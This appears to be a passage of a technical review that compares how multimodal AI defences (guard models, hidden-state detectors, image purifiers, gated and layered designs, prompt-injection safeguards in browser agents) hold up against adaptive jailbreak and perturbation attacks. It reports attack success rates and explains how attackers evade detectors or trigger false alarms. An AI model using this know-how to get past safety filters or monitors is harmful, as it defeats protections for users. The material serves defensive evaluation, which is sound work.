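The study shows that successful attacks exist, but it doesn't estimate how often real attackers would find them. A commercial service can limit requests or suspend an account after repeated alarms, and few attackers have the resources of a large research team. Once someone has found a working attack, though, others may be able to copy it with almost no effort.

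Detectors that read a text model's hidden states have also failed against adaptive attackers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites experiments in which attackers obtained harmful answers while keeping the hidden states close to those of harmless requests. Even a detector that compared thousands of hidden-state values at once failed. Learning to Detect, HiddenDetect and similar detectors apply the same idea to models that read images. These may be easier to evade, because pixels are easier to optimise than words, but the experiments on text models can't confirm this.

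The same paper reports that Circuit Breakers did well in its developers' own tests, but when another team made three changes to the attack used in those tests, the attack's success rate reached 100% on both released models.

### Guard models and induced false alarms

Meta tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, its guard model for images and text, against an attacker with full access to the guard. Chi and colleagues used 100 harmful conversations that included an image and measured how many the guard labelled safe:

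| Perturbation budget | Harmful prompts labelled safe | Harmful answers labelled safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 (no limit) | 82% | 27% |

A faint perturbation reduced the share of harmful prompts the guard caught from 79% to 30%. Checking the answer worked much better, apparently because the guard relies mainly on the answer's text, which the attacker can't edit directly, and makes little use of the image.

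The results for text were similar. Adding an optimised string to the prompt raised the share of harmful prompts labelled safe from 4% to 72%, but raised the share of harmful answers labelled safe only from 16% to 30%. Putting the string in the answer itself raised that second share to 75%. To do this in practice, an attacker would have to make the main model write the string without seeing the rest of its answer, or find a string that works with any answer.

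Chi and colleagues consider these figures a reasonable upper bound, partly because their attacker knew the harmful answer in advance, which a real service would hide if it blocked it. The attacks also only had to fool the guard, while a real jailbreak must also get a harmful answer from the main model. Still, a better attack on the guard could exceed this bound. The result for answers fits the theory that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

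Chi and colleagues mention that an attacker could also make the guard flag safe conversations, but say this doesn't seem like a useful goal. In August 2026, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* reported that altering harmless images made four guard models reject ordinary requests. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time when the attacker had full access to the guard.

### Adaptive tests of other multimodal defences

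There is less evidence on other defences for MLLMs. The table compares their static and adaptive results. It includes the guard model for reference, with static figures that come from unaltered images. An attacker who knows "everything" knows the model and the defence, but not the random choices the defence makes for each request. For the defences in the last three rows, the study named did not include an adaptive test.

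| Defence | Strategy | What the adaptive attacker knew | Budget | Static result | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | Detection | Everything | 8/255 | 21% missed | 70% missed |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, answers | Detection | Everything, and the answer | 8/255 | 6% missed | 22% missed |
| MirrorCheck, one encoder | Detection | Everything | 8/255 | 90–97% accuracy | 71% accuracy |
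| MirrorCheck, ten encoders | Detection | Everything | 8/255 | 92–99% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
| Harmfulness detector on Qwen3-VL-8B | Detection | Replies to queries | 16 | 25.6% of attacks succeed | 46.8% succeed |
| DiffCAP | Mitigation | Everything | 8/255 | 67.5% of answers correct | 65.4% correct |
| PDA | Mitigation | Everything | 2/255 | 75% correct | 70% correct |
| F3 | Mitigation | Everything, but with a general-purpose attack | 8/255 (static: 16/255) | 54.9% correct | 60.2% correct |
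| HiddenDetect, in the *SelfGuard* study | Detection | Not tested | – | AUROC 0.98 | – |
| JailGuard, CIDER and AdaShield, in *MMJ-Bench* | Both | Not tested | – | 1–24% of attacks succeed | – |
| Steering directions, in the audit by Yin and colleagues | Mitigation | Not tested | – | 17–26 points more refusals | – |

The mitigations appear to hold up better than the detectors, but the developers of each defence ran its adaptive tests themselves, and the tests of the three mitigations show several of the signs of a weak attack.

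DiffCAP, the purifier that adds noise until the encoder's output settles, had the most careful test of the three. Fu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the stopping rule and ran two adaptive attacks, one of which averaged over random draws. The largest loss was in the caption score (CIDEr) of the open model OpenFlamingo, which fell from 91.1 under the static attack to 79.9 under the stronger adaptive attack. The undefended model scored 4.7 under the static attack, so DiffCAP still kept most of its protection.

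Averaging over the random draws should have made the attack stronger, but it made the attack weaker in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. For questions about text in photographs, the static attack did more damage to both defended models than the adaptive attack without averaging. Either the adaptive attacks were far from the best possible or the test was too small to tell them apart. Both are plausible, because Fu and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using 100 images per dataset, 50 steps per attack, a crude approximation of the purifier's gradient and only three random draws for the average. An attacker with one valuable target could use far more computation on a single image.

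The defence in *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the image unchanged. It rewords the question in five ways, splits each version into three simpler questions and combines the answers. For example, if an attacked model mistakes a T-shirt for jeans, one of the simpler questions might be which part of the body the garment covers. The full version of the defence takes 15.5 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence.

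With PDA, the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 75% of questions about everyday photographs under the static attack, and between 70% and 74% under three adaptive ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that PDA's gains don't depend on the attacker being unaware of the defence. But their attack left the undefended model with 45% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 39% at 8/255, whereas Fu and colleagues reduced the same model to 2.9% at 2/255 on questions from the same collection. The two teams used different samples, and their clean-image accuracy also differs (86% and 74.5%), but this can't account for most of the gap. PDA hasn't yet been tested against an attack as strong as the one in the DiffCAP study.

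The adaptive attacks on PDA also hurt the undefended model more than the static attack did. On a set of unusual photographs of objects, the undefended model's accuracy was 25% under the static attack and 20% to 23% under the adaptive attacks. With PDA, accuracy was 57% under the static attack and 53% to 55% under the adaptive attacks. Much of PDA's small loss could therefore be because the adaptive attacks were stronger in general, rather than because the attacker knew about PDA.

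F3, which uses the model's attention to purify an image, scored higher against an attacker who knew the defence, probably because that attacker had a smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 54.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the static test, with a budget of 16/255, and 60.2 in the adaptive test, with a budget of 8/255. The adaptive attack was also a standard one for defences that use randomness, and the paper describes no changes to target F3's use of attention.

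In the same adaptive test, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 33.0 with image compression and 43.1 with random resizing and padding, so F3 beat these simpler defences. But in a separate adaptive test on captions, the attack was mild, lowering the undefended model's CIDEr score only from 154.5 to 99.5. F3 therefore had little damage to repair, and it raised the score to 116.5.

MirrorCheck has the most puzzling results of the detectors. It compares an image with one generated from the model's description of it. Fares and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew every generator and encoder that the detector picks from at random. With one encoder and the highest level of added noise, accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 90% or 97% under two static attacks on the same captioning model. With ten encoders, accuracy was 99%, compared with 92% or 99% under the static attacks.

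More encoders may well make MirrorCheck harder to evade, since one image then has to fool all of them. But if the detector really does better against the adaptive attack than against an older one, the attacker should use the older one. The test also used only ten pairs of an image and a target caption. Even if MirrorCheck had caught all ten attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, because a detector with that miss rate would still catch ten in a row 5% of the time. For this test, Fares and colleagues report detection accuracy but not how often the attacks produced the target caption.

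The attack on the harmfulness detector went more as one would expect. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, the attacker targeted the detector but could only send queries. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attacker's success rate nearly doubled, rising steadily from 25.6% with unaltered images to 46.8% at the largest budget, though the paper describes this as a graceful decline in protection. Training the detector to resist such attacks lowered the rate to 40.8%, undoing just over a quarter of the increase. Attacks that altered both the image and the text succeeded most often.

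Jing and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on images that an attacker had optimised to make the model produce harmful answers, but not to evade the detector. In the version for a 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.98 both at a budget of 16/255 and with no limit. Removing the limit gave the attacker much more freedom, but the attacker didn't use it to hide from the detector.

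## Does combining detection and mitigation work better?

An attack tuned to evade a detector may still fail against a mitigation, so defenders often use both. They combine them in two main ways. In a gated design, the mitigation runs on inputs the detector flags, and the others go to the model untreated. In a layered design, the detector blocks the inputs it flags, and the mitigation runs on the rest.

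### The arithmetic of two imperfect defences

Suppose every attack would succeed against the undefended model. The detector misses a share $m=20\%$ of attacks, the mitigation fails on a share $f=30\%$, and a share $b$ of attacks defeats both. Either failure is enough to get an attack through the gated design, while the layered design lets through only attacks that defeat both:

$$a_{\text{gated}}=m+f-b,\qquad a_{\text{layered}}=b$$

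| Overlap between the failures | Mitigation alone | Gated | Layered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Independent failures | 30% | 44% | 6% |
| As much as possible | 30% | 30% | 20% |

A gate therefore never stops more attacks than running the same mitigation on every input, but it spoils fewer harmless requests. Suppose the detector flags 5% of harmless requests and the mitigation spoils 4% of those it treats. If these errors are independent, the mitigation alone spoils 4% of harmless requests, the gated design 0.2% and the layered design 8.8%. Because attacks are rare, the gate also saves time on most traffic by letting 95% of harmless requests skip the mitigation.

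ECSO, which rewrites only the answers that the model judges harmful, is a gated design. BlueSuffix has no gate and cleans every request.

How often detection and mitigation fail on the same image depends on the attack. A faint perturbation is hard to detect but fairly easy to remove, and the reverse is true of a strong one, so a pixel detector and a purifier may rarely fail together. Text drawn in an image usually gets past both. An attacker who knows about a layered defence will also look for inputs that defeat both parts, so the 6% applies only to attackers who don't adapt. Against a gated design, the attacker can target whichever part is weaker.

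### Repairing only suspicious images

*TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a gated defence for image classifiers built on CLIP. The method, test-time padding, adds a plain border to the image and compares CLIP's vectors for the image with and without it. If their cosine similarity is above 0.8, the system treats the image as clean and classifies it as usual.

Otherwise, it makes 64 randomly altered views of the image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It adds a border to each and adjusts the border's pixel values by one gradient step to make the predictions more confident. It then combines the predictions in a weighted vote, giving more weight to views whose vectors are close to that of the padded image and far from that of the attacked one.

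The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 for the attacked images. TTC is an earlier gated defence.

| Defence | Images it repairs | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 57.4% | 0.0% |
| Plain average over altered views | All | 50.1% | 34.3% |
| R-TPT | All | 57.3% | 35.3% |
| TTC | Flagged only | 56.7% | 6.8% |
| Test-time padding | Flagged only | 57.1% | 39.7% |

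Li and colleagues attribute TTC's poor result mainly to its detector, which assumes that attacked images change less than clean ones under slight noise. TTC also repairs images differently, so the detector may not explain the whole gap. The padding detector was right 98.5% of the time in a separate test with black borders. Its few errors can't explain most of the 17 points that test-time padding still loses under attack, so the repair step must be weaker than the detector.

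The R-TPT row shows that a gate isn't always needed to preserve performance on clean images. R-TPT adapts the classifier's text prompt for every image, yet loses only 0.1 points on clean ones.

The main experiments don't include an attacker who targets the padding check. Such an attacker could look for an image that CLIP misclassifies the same way with and without a border. The check would then treat the image as clean and send it to the undefended classifier.

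Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, designed a gated defence for multimodal models that describe images. It does the cheap checks first:

1. The system makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and compressing. The vision encoder turns them all into vectors in one batch. If these are similar enough to the original's vector, the model answers from the original image as usual.
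2. If not, the model describes the original and each copy, producing eleven descriptions.
3. JailGuard's divergence test compares the descriptions. If they agree, the user gets the description of the original image.
4. If they disagree, a larger language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, merges them. It keeps what most of the descriptions share and never sees the image.

VALD takes 1.9 seconds on an image that passes its first check, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence. An image that fails goes through the full process, which takes 22.9 seconds. SmoothVLM, which has no such first check, takes 52.7 seconds. When 5% of images were attacked, VALD averaged 3.8 seconds. With almost no attacks, the average would be about 2.9 seconds by these figures, because the first check still sends about 5% of clean images on to the slow steps.

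Kadvil and colleagues scored each image description by how similar its meaning was to a human-written one. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.722 without a defence and 0.723 with VALD. One attack lowered the undefended score to 0.268. Under the same attack, the model scored 0.716 with VALD and 0.679 with SmoothVLM.

In a test that ran the full defence on every image, the scores under attack hardly changed, although by the arithmetic above, removing the gate should stop more attacks. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the detector missed 8.8% of the images altered by one attack, yet the score was 0.704 with the gate and 0.705 without it. Kadvil and colleagues infer that the missed attacks had little effect on the model. The miss rate that matters for a gate is therefore the one among attacks that would have worked. JailGuard showed the opposite pattern in *MMJ-Bench*, missing a larger share of the successful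 attacks than of all attempts.

The gate in VALD saves time but does not improve quality. Treating every clean image would have raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.723 to 0.733, perhaps because merging several descriptions removes occasional mistakes. But merging can reinforce a mistake. For one heavily perturbed picture of two motorcycles, the model reported three in most of the altered copies, and the final description repeated the error.

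One of the attacks in the study, M-Attack, uses cropping while computing its perturbation. Against it, a version of VALD that only crops scored 0.359, the same as no defence, while the mixture of four alterations scored 0.673. Mixing alterations helps against an attacker who has prepared for one of them. Kadvil and colleagues did not test an attacker who prepares for all four and tries to pass the first check.

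### Choosing a treatment for each kind of attack

A detector can also determine which mitigation is used. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for driving models in which a detector sorts camera images into those that are clean, those with an adversarial patch and those with a perturbation spread over the whole frame.

The detector tries to reconstruct the image block by block and measures the error in each block. A large total error suggests an attack. If much of the error lies in one connected region, the detector reports a patch, and the system covers that region in grey. If the error is spread out, the system leaves the image unchanged and corrects the prompt.

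The system corrects the prompt by first using CLIP to compare it with the image. If they match poorly, it moves the prompt's vector closer to the image's vector in three steps, with a penalty for straying too far from the original request. It then finds the vocabulary entries nearest to the result and appends them to the prompt. One corrected prompt in the paper includes fragments such as "pleasedel" and "remncar". Because CLIP processes the attacked image, the correction could move the prompt towards the attacker's content if the perturbation also misleads CLIP. The system uses randomly altered versions of the image, which may reduce this risk.

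The three-way detector had an F1 of 73.94% and an accuracy of 71.89% on driving images, so it chose the wrong category more than a quarter of the time. The gains were small for perturbations and larger for patches. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the driving model Dolphins. The patch scores use a different set of questions and a different scoring method.

| Images | Undefended | NutVLM | Gain |
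|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 45.03 | 46.83 | 1.80 |
| Strongest perturbation | 40.86 | 41.74 | 0.88 |
| Patches, average over all levels | 52.48 | 56.31 | 3.83 |

NutVLM helped more on clean images than under the strongest perturbation, which suggests that much of its benefit doesn't come from countering attacks. Scores on some tasks also fell even though the average rose. Under the strongest perturbation, the score for questions about traffic lights fell from 59.03 to 54.77 with NutVLM, while scores for weather and time of day rose.

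Peng and colleagues also tested each treatment on both kinds of attack. The choice of treatment mattered against patches, where masking scored 56.31 and prompt correction 54.01. Against perturbations, prompt correction averaged 44.99 and masking 44.80, but even that small advantage is doubtful. The comparison lists a score of 46.83 for prompt correction at the weakest attack level, while the main results list 45.71. With the lower figure, prompt correction averages 44.77, slightly below masking.

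Prompt correction reduced the speed from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second. This adds only about a tenth of a second to the more than two seconds that the undefended model already needs per frame.

### Adding harmless examples in uncertain cases

Some jailbreaks fill the prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* presents a defence that adds harmless examples to counteract them. The paper models the language model as having a safe and a harmful mode, with the examples as evidence about which one to use:

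$$\Pr(\text{harmful mode})=\sigma\Big(L_0+\sum_i\alpha_i-\sum_j\beta_j\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

$L_0$ is negative for a model with safety training. Each harmful example adds some $\alpha_i$, and each harmless one subtracts some $\beta_j$. If $L_0=-3$ and each $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ is 0.5, eight harmful examples bring the sum to 1 and the probability to 73%. Adding five harmless ones lowers the sum to −1.5 and the probability to 18%.

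Attacks succeed more often as the number of harmful examples increases. With perturbed images, the success rate rose from 26% with no examples to 65% with twelve on Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 16% to 52% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A similar formula, fitted to some of the measurements, predicted other measured success rates to within about three percentage points on average.

Adding harmless examples to every prompt lowers performance on ordinary tasks, so the defence first uses a detector built on CLIP to estimate each prompt's risk. If the risk is low, the prompt goes to the model unchanged. If it is intermediate, the system inserts five harmless examples just before the user's question. If it is high, the system refuses. The defence therefore combines gated mitigation with a blocking detector.

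On Qwen3-VL-8B, this reduced the success of image attacks from 57.65% to 25.61% and lowered the average score on ordinary benchmarks only from 72.1 to 71.5. The system refused 25.1% of the attacks, inserted examples into 74.6% and let 0.3% through untreated. Refusals alone reduced attack success to 46.79%, preventing about 11 successes per 100 attacks. This means that about 43% of the refused attacks, which the detector had rated riskiest, would have worked without any defense, compared with about 62% of the others.

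Inserting harmless examples into every prompt, without a gate or refusals, left the attack success rate at 38.10%. The gated version did better even without its refusals, at 34.89%, although it added examples to fewer attacks. The two versions may have used different examples or placed them differently.

As noted earlier, an attacker who also tries to lower the detector's risk estimate can nearly double the success of image attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B. Text attacks and attacks that altered both image and text gained about as much. At the largest budget, the success rate of text attacks rose from 24.39% to 45.15%. A hardened detector, trained to resist such attacks, lowered it to 39.24%. For attacks that altered both image and text, the rate rose from 28.00% to 51.39%, and the hardened detector lowered it to 44.73%.

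The results for image attacks on all five models show how much the defence depends on its gate. The last column shows how well the simpler defence, which adds harmless examples to every prompt, works against the original attack.

| Model | No defence | Gated, original attack | Gated, adaptive attack | Hardened gate, adaptive attack | Examples in every prompt, original attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
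| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.61% | 33.85% | 61.68% | 53.84% | 50.15% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.92% | 31.57% | 59.11% | 51.49% | 46.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.65% | 25.61% | 46.80% | 40.79% | 38.10% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.87% | 24.40% | 46.40% | 39.81% | 36.65% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.32% | 24.45% | 47.29% | 40.47% | 36.08% |

Under the adaptive attack, the gated defence kept about a third of its protection on Qwen3-VL-8B and a fifth or less on the other models. On every model, even the hardened gate let through more attacks than the simpler defence had under the original attack. The simpler defence has no detector to fool, so this adaptive attack would give little advantage against it. An attacker could still adapt in another way, such as by adding more harmful examples, but the paper does not test this. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the simpler defence lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by 1.8 points, compared with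 0.6 for the gated one. An operator who expects adaptive attackers might accept the larger drop.

### Layers in deployed products

AI agents that use a web browser or control a computer through its screen are exposed to instructions hidden in whatever they view. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured the layers of its defence separately by comparing three configurations of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome: the model alone, the model with the original safeguards and the model with improved ones. The adaptive attacker combined many techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic credits its progress against these attacks to both a more robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the new safeguards. Training the model to ignore injected instructions is a form of mitigation, and it protects the user even when other safeguards miss the attack.

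VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, one attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a system through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes.

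In the same figures, failures tend to cluster. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The actual success rate was slightly lower than that even after 200 attempts, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. Multiplying the failure rates of two layers also assumes independence, which can mislead because an unusually effective attack may get through both.

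Newer models have done much better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved more on prompt injection than on any of the company's other safety tests for agents, including those for computer and browser use. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

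These tests differ from the one for Opus 4.6, so the figures don't show how much the rate fell between the two models. Although no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true rate for similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, since a system with that rate would pass all 129 about 5% of the time. The zero is also for the whole product, so it doesn't show whether the model ignored the injections or another safeguard caught them.
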